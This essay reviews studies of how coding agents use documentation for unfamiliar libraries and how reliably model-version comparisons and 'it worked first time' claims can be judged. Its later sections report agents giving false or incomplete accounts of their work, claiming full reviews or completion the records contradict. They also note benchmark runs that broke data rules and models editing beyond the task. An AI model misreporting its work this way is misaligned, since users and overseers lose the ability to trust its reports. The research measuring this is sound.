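Brainfuck's full reference fits on a card, but a software library can have thousands of functions, so someone has to choose which parts of the documentation to give the model. In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of documentation help. They compared versions of Python libraries from before December 2023 with recent ones to find functions that were new or had changed. For each function, they wrote tasks in which the model fills in a missing part of a program.

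The researchers kept a task only if the model being tested failed it three times without help and a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, could solve it with full documentation. For the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this left 1,670 tasks covering 856 functions and other interfaces. The researchers then gave the tested models different parts of the documentation.

| What the model received | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
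| Nothing | 0.8% |
| An explanation of how the function works | 3.2% |
| The function's name | 20.4% |
| Its signature (name and parameters) | 43.0% |
| Its source code | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Signature and examples | 69.5% |
| Everything | 71.4% |

Examples alone gave nearly all the benefit of the full documentation. The explanation was almost useless by itself, mainly because only 14% of the programs the model wrote with it called the right function.

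The 0.8% score doesn't measure how often models fail on new functions in general, because the researchers had removed the tasks that the model could already do. They removed few, though, since the model failed all three attempts at 2,145 of the 2,329 candidate tasks.

GPT-5-mini had also written the examples, and the tasks were partly based on them. With fresh examples, the score was about seven points lower but still well above the score for signatures.

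Adding function signatures to the usage examples in the documentation raised the score by 10.2 points for functions whose parameters had changed, but by only 0.7 points for new functions. For instance, one function in the image-generation library `diffusers` gained a parameter called `output_type`. An example that omits it looks like a call to the old version, but the signature shows the new parameter.

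Even with everything supplied, Qwen solved 86.0% of the easy tasks and only 44.4% of the hard ones, in which the function is part of a longer program. A pass also doesn't guarantee a correct program, because the grader checked that the program ran and used the function as the reference solution did, but did not compare the final output.

All six models in the study were small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. With full documentation, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved about 85% of its tasks. Current frontier models would probably do better, and would already have learned many of these functions in training. The advantage of examples is more likely to carry over to them than the percentages, since it held for all six models.

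### What search loses

Programmers seldom know in advance which documentation an agent will need, so Liu and colleagues replaced the right documentation with search results. A program compared each task with the documentation for all the candidate functions in the same field and put the five closest passages into the prompt. Qwen's score fell from 71.4% to 51.0%.

The search found nothing about the right function for 378 of the 1,670 tasks. Qwen solved 1.9% of these, compared with 60.1% when it had the right documentation. These failed searches account for about 13 of the 20 percentage points lost.

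The other seven points come from tasks where the search did find something about the right function. Qwen solved 65.3% of these with the search results and 74.7% with the documentation supplied directly. The search program cut long documentation into pieces, so it could return the explanation without the examples. The results also contained passages about other functions, which may have distracted the model.

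Qwen got only one set of results, but a coding agent could avoid some of these problems by opening the whole page or searching again in different words. To search well, though, the agent has to recognise when a result is wrong, which is harder on a platform it doesn't know.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether training can teach a model to use documentation better. They trained Qwen on tasks about some functions, then tested it on tasks about others. The training prompts always included documentation for two unrelated functions and usually included the right documentation too. Qwen's score with full documentation rose from 71.3% to 85.3%, but it solved only 1.7% of the tasks without any documentation.

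A new model version could improve in the same way. It might know no more about a company's library than the old version did, but write much better code for it when given the manual. A closed-book test would not show that improvement.

### Private libraries and whole projects

Tasks that combine several unfamiliar functions are harder, even with exact documentation. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used two public libraries from 2024, `ndonnx` and `numba-cuda`, as stand-ins for private ones because the chosen models had probably not seen them. Each task's prompt included the signature and a clear description of every function the solution needed, so errors could not come from a failed search for documentation.

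On the 187 `numba-cuda` tasks, this raised DeepSeek-V3 from 30.0% to 39.0% and the largest Llama 3.1 model in the test from 35.9% to 44.2%. The starting scores are well above zero partly because models could solve some tasks with ordinary code instead of the library.

A smaller model failed two tasks despite having the relevant documentation. According to its description, `ndonnx.multiply` needs at least one `ndonnx` array as input. The model had the function for converting its data into such an array but didn't call it. In the other task, it had the signature `where(cond, a, b)` but called the function with only one argument.

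These results probably understate how much documentation helps today. The models date from 2024 or earlier, they could not run the code, and the prompt contained no usage examples. Both failures produced error messages, so a current agent would very likely have corrected them after one run.

For *KoCo-Bench*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected frameworks created since March 2024 and real projects built on them, then asked models to write the projects' core functions. Agents could read the framework's documentation, source code and examples, and could run code to test their work. The table gives pass@1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by itself and in Claude Code with all this material.

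| Type of framework | Model alone | In Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 7.6% | 13.6% |
| Building AI agents | 5.8% | 38.5% |
| Retrieving documents for a model | 0.0% | 62.5% |
| Making models smaller or faster | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| Average | 6.1% | 34.2% |

None of the ten models in the study could solve any of the retrieval-framework tasks alone, but Claude Code solved most of them, which is the clearest case of tools making up for missing knowledge. On reinforcement-learning frameworks the gain was only six points, so access to the material was clearly not enough there. Claude Code also used about 620,000 tokens per task, about 350 times as many as the model alone.

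An open Qwen model scored 5.2% on its own, but 4.5% and 3.6% as an agent in two open-source harnesses, where it often lost track of the task or repeated the same searches. Sonnet 4.5 is several generations old, so its 34.2% is no longer a good estimate of what agents can do with a new framework.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports a more recent result on code that is actually private. The company licensed production codebases from other businesses and ran eight agents on ten tasks, eight times each. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest at 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 33.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 16.2%.

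In one task, the agent has to correct the tax on invoices. Some businesses on the platform set their own rate, some use an outside tax service, and some collect no tax. The agent has to find out which rules apply, call the right account at the tax service, and report each sale after payment.

Real-SWE shows that even the best agents of September 2026 fail most of the time on this kind of work, but it doesn't show how often missing platform knowledge is the cause. An agent could also fail because it misunderstood a business rule or overlooked a file. The comparison between models is also rough because there are only ten tasks. If a new version reliably solved one more task, its score would rise by ten points.

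### Agents that leave the manual unread

Documentation helps only if the agent opens it. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes a test of this by the company behind Next.js, a widely used framework for building websites. The tasks needed functions from Next.js 16 that the models had not seen in training. Vercel tried four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Tasks passed |
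| --- | --- |
| No documentation | 53% |
| A "skill", a package of documentation that the agent can choose to open | 53% |
| The skill, plus an instruction to use it | 79% |
| An index of the documentation in `AGENTS.md`, a file that is always in the prompt | 100% |

In 56% of cases, Vercel's agent never opened the optional documentation package. Instructing the agent to use it solved most of that problem, but the wording mattered. When told to read the documentation before anything else, the agent wrote one page correctly but missed a necessary change to the project's configuration file. It got both right when told to explore the project first.

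The index was only eight kilobytes and contained no explanations, just a list of where to find each topic and an instruction to the agent to prefer the documentation to its memory. Vercel doesn't name the model or give the number of tasks. Its percentages are consistent with 19 tasks, in which case the rise from 79% to 100% is a difference of four tasks. The test is small and Vercel has an interest in the result, but the unopened package shows that an agent may not read documentation it has access to.

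Agents also seem to differ in how often they read documentation. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) reports documentation activity in 62.6% of Claude Code sessions and 37.2% of Codex sessions. There were only 43 Codex sessions, and people may have used the two agents for different work.

An agent is especially unlikely to look something up when it already has an answer. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents had experience with an earlier version of an interface. The old way of saving a change still ran without an error, but the change didn't take effect. In one set of 350 runs, agents had access to complete, current documentation, but in at least 332 runs the agent made its first change without consulting the documentation.

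Many of these runs succeeded because the agent read back the data it had saved. It succeeded in 94 of the 97 runs where it used the old method and then made this check, but failed in 183 of the 184 where it used the old method without checking. Almost all the failed runs still ended with a message that the job was done.

### The same versions with and without documentation

The Next.js team now publishes results for many successive model versions, each with and without the bundled documentation. These are the results for some Claude models:

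| Version | Without documentation | With documentation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 36% | 64% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 43% | 75% |
| Opus 4.6 | 57% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 57% | 75% |
| Opus 4.8 | 68% | 75% |
| Opus 5 | 96% | 100% |
| Opus 5.5 (high) | 100% | 100% |

The score rose by 11 points from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 without documentation, but did not rise with it. A programmer whose projects already included the documentation might have noticed no difference between the two versions.

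The older scores may be too low, because the page counts any task that an old version never ran as a failure. Eight superseded models from five developers all score 75% with documentation, which would be 21 of 28 tasks. Most likely, they passed every task they ran and the team added the other seven later. This could explain much of the apparent improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. If Opus 4.8 had passed all seven missing tasks, its score without documentation would be only one task below that of Opus 5.

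The scoring is also lenient, because a model passes a task if any of its four attempts succeeds. Nuxt's *AI Agent Evaluations*, a similar page for another web framework, lists first-try results separately. On that page, GPT-6.2 Astra has a success rate of 97% but a first-try rate of 84%.

The newest models hardly need the bundled documentation for Next.js. One likely reason is that their training text already covered the new functions. Next.js 16.2 came out in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 has a May 2026 training cutoff, so it could have learned them.

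A change in the project can also look like an improvement in the model. Next.js (2026) has included the documentation file in new projects by default since version 16.2. The file shown in the Next.js guide contains a warning that the framework may differ from an agent's training data and an instruction to read the relevant page before writing code. Someone who tried an old model on a project created in January and a new model on one created in April could easily credit the new model with an improvement that came from this file.

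### When running the code doesn't reveal the answer

Esoteric languages are ideal for experiments because a run takes almost no time or compute and the output is clearly right or wrong. Many obscure platforms are much harder to experiment on.

An agent may have no device to test on. Without the `pumpkit` pump, for example, it can only test its code against a simulation. If it wrongly believes the flow rate is in millilitres, it will probably write a simulated pump that also uses millilitres, and every test will pass. Even with the real pump connected, somebody would have to measure the liquid to discover the mistake.

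Other experiments are too expensive or risky. An agent can't use a company's real invoices to test different ways of reporting sales to a tax authority. Specific Labs therefore provided test accounts and emulators, which are programs that imitate an outside service. But an emulator reproduces only the behaviour its makers knew about and chose to include. It probably lacks any undocumented quirks of the real service, so code that passes every test may still fail in use.

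Benchmarks also favour platforms on which experiments are quick and easy. Sharma and colleagues left Unlambda out of their agent study because its interpreter was too slow. Liu and colleagues ran code without a network connection and with a 30-second limit. For their largest model, they also dropped all 71 candidate tasks on the machine-learning library PyTorch because some needed too much memory. Researchers have good reasons for such choices, but the resulting benchmarks probably overstate how well agents can make up for missing knowledge on other platforms.

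Faults that appear only occasionally are perhaps the hardest to find. Suppose a service mishandles one request in 1,000, at random. The chance that an agent sees the fault at least once in 100 test requests is

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 0.095$$

or less than 10%. It would need about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance.

Many rare faults occur only under specific conditions, so they are easier to find by running code if the tester knows those conditions. If a database driver fails only during the hour when clocks go back, a million requests on an ordinary afternoon will not reveal the fault. A programmer who knows about it can set the clock on a test machine and reproduce it in one run. An agent that has never heard of it would have to think of testing that hour, so it still needs some platform knowledge to choose a useful experiment.

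## What can one person's comparison of two versions show?

Most programmers judge a new model version by giving it a task of their own, often one the previous version failed. Nate Schmidt, who evaluates models at Cursor, which makes a coding agent, did this with a spaceflight simulator. Anthropic, which sells both models, published the account on its website in *Working at the frontier*.

### The moon landing

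Schmidt connected Claude Opus to a simulator that a program can control. He gave it a one-line prompt to build a rocket and land it on the moon, then left it running on a second monitor for 12 to 16 hours. The rocket ran out of fuel in orbit. Opus then added a lot more fuel, which made the rocket too heavy to leave the atmosphere.

A few weeks later, Schmidt gave the same prompt to Claude Fable 5. Its first rocket went into low orbit and came back down. Fable 5 had planned this flight as a trial to collect measurements for the next one, though it looked like the earlier failure until Schmidt read the transcript. Fable 5 put a lander on the moon a few attempts later, and the whole session took a couple of hours.

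| | Known | Unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Versions | Claude Fable 5 and "Claude Opus" | Which Opus |
| Runs | One session with each, with several launches in a session | Whether Schmidt repeated either session |
| Prompt | The same single line | Whether Schmidt gave any help later |
| Settings | Nothing | Effort setting and any limits on time or cost |
| Harness | The model could control the simulator | Which simulator and harness, whether they changed, and whether the model could read a manual |
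| Selection | This was one of Schmidt's favourite personal tests | How the other personal tests went, and how Anthropic chose this story |

The missing Opus version number matters because Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026 and Opus 4.8 in late May, shortly before Fable 5. If Schmidt used Opus 4.7, the result can't show whether Fable 5 improved on Opus 4.8.

One failure followed by one success is also weak evidence of a difference. If both versions have the same chance $p$ of landing in a session, the old one fails and the new one succeeds with probability

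$$p(1-p)$$

which reaches 25% when $p$ is one half. Two equally good models could therefore produce Schmidt's result up to a quarter of the time. Twelve hours of failed launches may sound like dozens of separate failures, but they all belonged to one session, and a bad plan in the first hour could have spoiled the rest.

Schmidt's story also has little to do with platform knowledge. Both models could operate the simulator well enough to launch a rocket, and Schmidt credits Fable 5 with thinking about the entire mission, while Opus reacted to whatever had just happened. However, flying a trial mission to take measurements is a way to find out facts a model doesn't already know. We don't know whether Fable 5 also remembers more about spaceflight simulators.

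### The same games for every model

Senko Rašić's *Vibecode Benchmarks* gives every model projects from the same small set, which makes the results much easier to compare. In September 2026 the set had four games: a small real-time strategy game, Minesweeper, a Minecraft-like block world, and a flight simulator. Each model builds a game from one request. Rašić publishes the playable game and its code, along with the harness and effort setting for most of the recent entries. Readers can play the games from two versions and compare them for themselves, which they can't do with Schmidt's lander.

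Rašić also lists cost and time for the two newest Opus versions. Opus 5 built the three larger games for $64 in 180 minutes, and Opus 5.5 built them for $39 in 141 minutes, both in Claude Code at the "xhigh" effort setting. Each version built each game only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

Some of the earlier entries are harder to compare. For the strategy game, Opus 4.8 ran in a mode called "ultracode", and two weeks later Rašić ran Fable 5 from a phone. Sonnet 5's game includes a fix for one reported bug. Rašić records these differences, so readers can allow for them. But the collection has no scores. Browser games also use some of the best-known technology in programming, so readers could learn little about rare platforms from even a perfect record.

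Giving two models the same prompt doesn't keep everything else the same. In *Moonlight & Mayhem (Raccoon Heist by Codex + GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra)*, Willison (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a prompt that Fable 5 had already used to make a game about thieving raccoons, and got a much better game. But GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's harness, in a mode that makes heavy use of additional agents, and it made the textures with an image generator. Any of these could explain the improvement.

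### Why a new version looks good on old failures

People usually try a new version on tasks the old one failed, and seldom on tasks it did well. This alone makes the new version look better.

Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks and two equally good versions of a model. Each version has a 90% chance of solving each of the 50 easy tasks and a 30% chance of solving each of the 50 hard ones.

| Tasks | Old version fails | New version then solves |
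| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 easy | 5 | 4.5 |
| 50 hard | 35 | 10.5 |
| All 100 | 40 | 15 |

On average, the programmer sees the new version solve 15 of the 40 tasks that the old one failed. The old version would also solve about 15 of them if the programmer ran it again, so the apparent improvement is what statisticians call regression to the mean. The new version would also fail about 15 of the 60 tasks that the old one solved, but the programmer never finds out because nobody reruns a job that worked.

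Real agents show the same pattern. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One agent, built on the open model DeepSWE-Preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single try and 52.9% in at least one of five tries. Four more tries would therefore recover 18.5 of the 65.6 percentage points it failed at first, or about 28% of its failures, with no change to the agent. For a stronger agent, built on Devstral 2, the figure is about 35%.

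Successes are just as unreliable. The DeepSWE-Preview agent solved only 15.5% of the tasks on all five tries, so it would fail at least once in the next four tries on more than half of the tasks it solved the first time.

Some programmers keep a private collection of prompts to try on each new model, and the prompts that stay interesting are usually the ones that models still fail. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the developer Taelin, who reported after an hour with Fable 5 that it had solved every one of these "pet prompts", including puzzles in lambda calculus, a mathematical notation for functions. Solving every prompt is much better evidence than solving one. In the example above, a version that was no better than the old one would have a 37.5% chance of solving each task the old one had failed, and would solve five out of five less than 1% of the time. Taelin's report is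 stronger evidence if there were many prompts and older versions had tried them many times.

### How much identical runs differ

A model usually picks each piece of its output partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the output should be the same every time, but rounding and the way servers process many requests together still cause small differences. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same agent on the same task often diverge within the first few percent of the text and then follow different strategies. The gap between the best and worst scores in ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and its temperature.

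Those are scores over 500 tasks, where much of the luck cancels out. Someone who tries a single task has no such protection.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied one task with 584 runs. Each agent had to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late, and the researchers scored the result on a million flights the agent had never seen. The score is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The starting program scored 0.7148.

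Part of the study closely resembles a model upgrade. Three agents each did the task 52 times with GLM-5.3 Flash and 52 times with the larger GLM-5.3. The larger model's results were 0.0091 higher on average, far more than chance would explain over so many runs. But someone who ran each model once would have seen the smaller one do better 28% of the time.

A simple formula gives nearly the same answer. If the true difference is $d$, and the scores of identical runs follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the weaker model wins a one-run comparison with probability

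$$\Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The typical standard deviation in the study was 0.0107, so the result is $\Phi(-0.60)$, or about 27%.

The larger model's advantage also depended on the agent. With one called pi, it was more than twice as big as with the other two. Two users with different agents could compare the same two models on the same task and disagree about whether the upgrade was worth paying for.

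Some versions score more consistently than others. In *EvoWeb* (2026), agents carry out ten successive requests on each of 32 web applications. Over three repeats of the whole test, Fable 5's scores had a standard deviation of 0.004. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 varied by about 0.025, 25 times the gap between their scores. Three repeats give only a rough estimate, but someone who ran those two models once each could easily see either one score higher.

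Results tend to vary most on long tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work across several business applications, found the most variation on complex tasks that involve more than one application. An early choice changes what the agent has to deal with next, so small differences grow. Spending hours designing, launching and redesigning a rocket is a task of this kind.

### What changes along with the version

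Weeks passed between Schmidt's two sessions, and the software around a model can change a lot in that time without the user noticing. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes in the spring of 2026.

| Change in Claude Code | Began | Ended | Versions affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium effort as the default instead of high | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
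| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| An instruction to keep answers short | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Programs that called the models directly through Anthropic's API did not have these problems.

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16, during these changes. A programmer who tried a job with Opus 4.6 on April 1 and with Opus 4.7 on April 24, without changing any settings, would have used Opus 4.6 at medium effort, possibly with the bug. Opus 4.7 would have run without the bug and at xhigh effort, its default by then. The programmer would think that only the model had changed.

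A test in the first days after the launch could instead have been unfair to Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed lines of the new instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. In one of those tests, the instruction to keep answers short had lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by about 3%.

Raising a model's effort setting often improves its score, but it can also lower it. Claude Opus 5 scored 25% at low effort, 39% at high and 44% at xhigh on FrontierBench, a set of 74 hard command-line tasks, according to its system card (Anthropic's report on the model's tests). On version 1.1 of Cognition's FrontierCode, however, it did best at medium effort, with 53.4%, and its score fell at settings above high.

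Anthropic attributes the lower scores at those settings to Opus 5's tendency to change more than the task requires, such as by tidying nearby code, which FrontierCode's grader penalises. A brief instruction to stay within the task restored the score on most of the affected tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* charts each model at the effort setting where it scores best, so a user who always chooses the maximum may get worse results from Opus 5 than the chart suggests.

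When Fable 5's safety filters detect a request related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5. The filters also catch harmless requests, and thezvi quotes a user who lost access to Fable 5 after asking a question in pure mathematics.

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how much Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8 can matter in programming. Mythos 5 is the same kind of model without the fallback. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, the filters were triggered and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task, so Fable 5's score, which is only slightly higher than Opus 4.8's, partly reflects Opus 4.8's work.

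Some obscure platform work is especially likely to trigger the filters. Anthropic published no Fable 5 result for ProgramBench, a test in which an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled form and documentation, because the cybersecurity filters block that kind of task. A programmer working out how an undocumented device driver behaves could well trigger the same filters and end up judging Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.

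A model can also change while keeping its name. Anthropic added another cybersecurity filter to Fable 5 before bringing it back in July after its suspension. Mercor, which runs the APEX benchmarks, then measured the model at 54.8% on its software engineering test, roughly 10 points lower than in June. That cut Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 by about half. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can adjust the filters at any time, so any score measured with them on may soon be out of date.

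**Harness.** On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, Fable 5 beats Opus 4.8 by 4.2 points when both run in Claude Code. When Fable 5 runs in another harness, Terminus 2, its lead over Opus 4.8 in Claude Code is only 1.5 points. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the smaller lead could be due to chance.

Anthropic has stopped using the Terminus 2 harness for its own Terminal-Bench results because, at xhigh effort, it timed out 2.7 times as often as the replacement. Scores can differ even with the same harness and effort setting. GPT-5.5 scored 81% when the leaderboard's maintainers ran it and 83% when Anthropic did.

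Anthropic's developers warn that prompts written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5. Keeping an old prompt full of warnings may therefore make the new version perform worse, but if the user rewrites the prompt, it becomes hard to tell whether the prompt or the model changed the result. A programmer who has spent an evening working out why an Oracle migration went wrong will also probably describe the job better the next time.

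If the agent can search the web, the newer version may also find pages that did not exist when the older version ran. The library's authors may have corrected the manual, or somebody may have answered the programmer's question on a forum. Anthropic guards against a similar problem when it tests its models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by stopping them from opening a long list of web addresses, including code repositories, blog posts and a forum thread.

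### What anecdotes are good for

A single verified success is enough to show that a version can do a task at least some of the time. If the lander really was standing on the simulated moon, Fable 5 can get one there from a one-line prompt. A single failure is much weaker evidence that a version can't do the task, because the next run may succeed.

Checking matters most when a result is surprisingly good. In the flight-delay study, ten of 312 runs broke the rules on how to use the data, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Schmidt's team was right to check when Fable 5 did very well on Cursor's own benchmark. They suspected that it might be cheating, so they read its reasoning on the hardest tasks and became convinced that it had solved problems no earlier model could.

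People who know a system well also notice failures that no test covers. Cursor built its benchmark because public scores had stopped matching what developers thought of the models. In one of its tasks, the user pastes in an error report with only the word "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong part of the program, and the agent has to notice the mistake. An expert on a rare platform may see a real change that would not show up in an average like Hua's.

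The Claude Code episode shows that users can notice a real decline and still misjudge its cause. Users were complaining by early March, and Fortune (2026) covered their anger in mid-April, but Anthropic did not at first reproduce the problems in its tests or in its staff's own use of the product. The company credits users' reports and specific, reproducible examples with making the fixes possible. But the faults were all in the harness, as Willison (2026) noted in *24th April 2026*, so anyone who concluded that Anthropic had weakened the model was wrong.

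Repeated failures are the most useful anecdotes to collect. If the old version can solve a task 30% of the time, it will still fail five times in a row about 17% of the time, but ten times in a row less than 3% of the time. Each try has to be in a fresh session, because ten tries in one conversation can all repeat the same early mistake. If the old version has failed ten times and the new one succeeds in several fresh sessions under the same conditions, luck is no longer a good explanation for the difference.

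Anthropic compared Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, which several human and automated reviews had missed. Given the faulty code changes and the other code needed to understand them, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. Both versions had the same code and the same question, but Anthropic doesn't give the number of runs, so the result is still an anecdote. A programmer can make the same comparison on a task that keeps failing by saving the prompt, the files as they were and a way to check the answer, then rerunning the old version alongside each new one.

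## How much does "it worked first time" prove?

Most people who read that a new model version did a hard job on the first attempt can't rerun the job, so they have only the claim. It may come from the coding agent's final report, the programmer who assigned the job, or the company that sells the model. Any of these sources can leave out most of what a reader needs to know, including what "worked" means.

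### What "worked" can leave out

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real session in which an agent was repairing a plugin that hung on start-up. The plugin was for OpenCode, an open-source coding tool. The agent rebuilt it, ran a start-up test that finished in 19 milliseconds, and told the user that the plugin should start normally. The user tried it immediately, and it hung again.

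The test result was genuine, but the test used a mock client in place of OpenCode's real services. It showed that the plugin could start on its own. Starting inside OpenCode depended on OpenCode behavior that the mock client didn't reproduce.

A test on the real platform can miss a fault too. Suppose an agent moves the phone-number application from MySQL to Oracle and writes this test for the function that lists people without a phone:

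```python
add_person("Ann", phone="555-0101")
assert people_without_phone() == []
```

The function still uses the old condition, `phone = ''`, which never matches a row in Oracle. The test passes only because the correct answer is an empty list. A careful tester would also add Cem, who has no phone, and catch the fault.

When the same agent writes the code and the tests, the same mistaken belief can end up in both, as happened with the simulated pump. Tests written by someone else avoid that problem, but project maintainers still reject many patches that pass them.

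Some faults affect only certain users. In a database task from Yang and colleagues' collection, the agent had to make sure that new, rebuilt and recovered tables all had the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete, but the code skipped any table that already had a composite key (a key made of several columns). A user with no such table could truthfully have posted that the code worked first time.

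Whether a program worked the first time also depends on what counts as a try. An agent may run its program, see it fail and repair it a dozen times before the user sees anything. Benchmarks count that as one try, which is reasonable because nobody helped. Corrections from the user are help, and people easily forget to count them. Yang and colleagues traced 286 cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. Resolving the problem took a median of three user messages, and nine or more in about a tenth of the cases. If the old version failed without help and the new one succeeded after three hints, the hints may explain the difference.

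### What agents report about their own work

An agent overclaims when it reports work or success that its own record contradicts. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built a test of this called OverclaimBench. It works as follows:

1. The agent receives a folder of documents or code and a request to review it, for example to decide whether a payments service is ready for release. The folder is small enough for the model to take in everything.
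2. Software records all the text that the agent's tools return. A file counts as read if the agent saw even one line that appears in no other file.
3. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compares the agent's report with the list of files it never read.

The agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs across 12 models. Of these 774 incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, because the agent either falsely claimed a complete review (409) or didn't mention the gap (213). It admitted the gap in the other 152. The table shows the results for six of the models, with 100 runs each.

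| Model | Read part of every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Fable 5 covered every file more often than Opus 5, but a larger share of its incomplete reviews were misleading (75%, against 59% for Opus 5). Smyth and colleagues found no sign that more capable models in either the Claude or the GPT family were more honest about incomplete reviews. A version that does more of the work may therefore be no more reliable in reporting what it left undone.

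Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had read part of every file.

OverclaimBench tests file review, not coding on an unfamiliar platform, and its designers made the folders demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming. Its percentages therefore don't apply to ordinary programming. But "I checked the manual" is very similar to "I reviewed every file", and the record of the agent's actions will show whether it opened the manual.

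Yang and colleagues studied ordinary programming, using sessions that developers of public projects had chosen to share. They first classified 339 claims that an agent had admitted were false or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of these, 235 (69.3%) overstated success:

- In 110, the agent reported work as complete when a required part was missing or wrong.
- In 71, the code did not work under some condition that the agent had said it would handle, as with the composite keys.
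- In 56, the agent treated a partial result as proof that the whole thing worked, as with the OpenCode plugin.

Two claims fell under more than one heading. The 69.3% is a share of admitted errors, so it doesn't show how often agents make them. To measure that, Yang and colleagues examined 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). The errors range from a useless repair to a miscounted to-do list, so this isn't the rate at which the work failed. The rate could differ for private company code, because the sessions came from public projects.

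For *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other AI agents, such as one that translates scientific papers. They then checked the coding agents' final reports against the records of what those agents had done. The records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on newly built agents and 3 of 19 on attempts to improve existing ones.

These rates are lower than Yang and colleagues' partly because the check was narrower. It covered claims of completion, and failure on a later hidden test didn't count against a report. In one of the nine cases, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required files for both example tasks, but it had never run the version it delivered.

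All nine contradicted reports were among the 40 reports of full completion. Wang and colleagues found no contradictions in the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. Twenty-one reports are too few to rule out an error rate of around 10%, but an agent's report of failure seems more trustworthy than its report of success.

In another part of the study, coding agents added features to existing AI agents and delivered a modified agent in 33 runs. In 13 of those runs, the modified agent itself overclaimed, reporting outcomes that its own logs or files contradicted.

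Even an accurate report of success may cover very few cases. Eleven of the newly built agents scored at least 90 out of 100 on the example cases their builders could see, but averaged 9.9 on hidden cases. One of them, built by Qwen3.6 to analyse databases, recognised requests by matching phrases copied from its two examples. It scored 96 on those examples and failed all six hidden cases. A user who tried only the two example requests would have seen it work both times.

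Users of newer models may have to watch for different mistakes. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions for moments when a developer objected to what the agent had done. These objections became less common over time, but a growing share of them involved the agent inaccurately reporting its own work.

The share of objections that are about false reports can rise even if false reports don't become more common. If objections fell from 10 to 6 per 100 sessions while that share rose from 15% to 25%, there would still be 1.5 objections about false reports per 100 sessions. The number of false reports is higher than the number of objections to them, because people don't object to false reports they believe.

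### What users feel and what they record

Programmers can misjudge how much AI helps them, even on software they know well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run for the AI evaluator METR with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and each task was randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI use.

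The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). At that rate, a job that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, compared with 48 minutes by the developers' overall estimate.

The measured times also came from the developers, who recorded how long they spent on each task. Those records contradicted their impression of the study as a whole. A programmer who writes down the time and number of corrections for each job therefore has better evidence than one who relies on a feeling at the end of the month.

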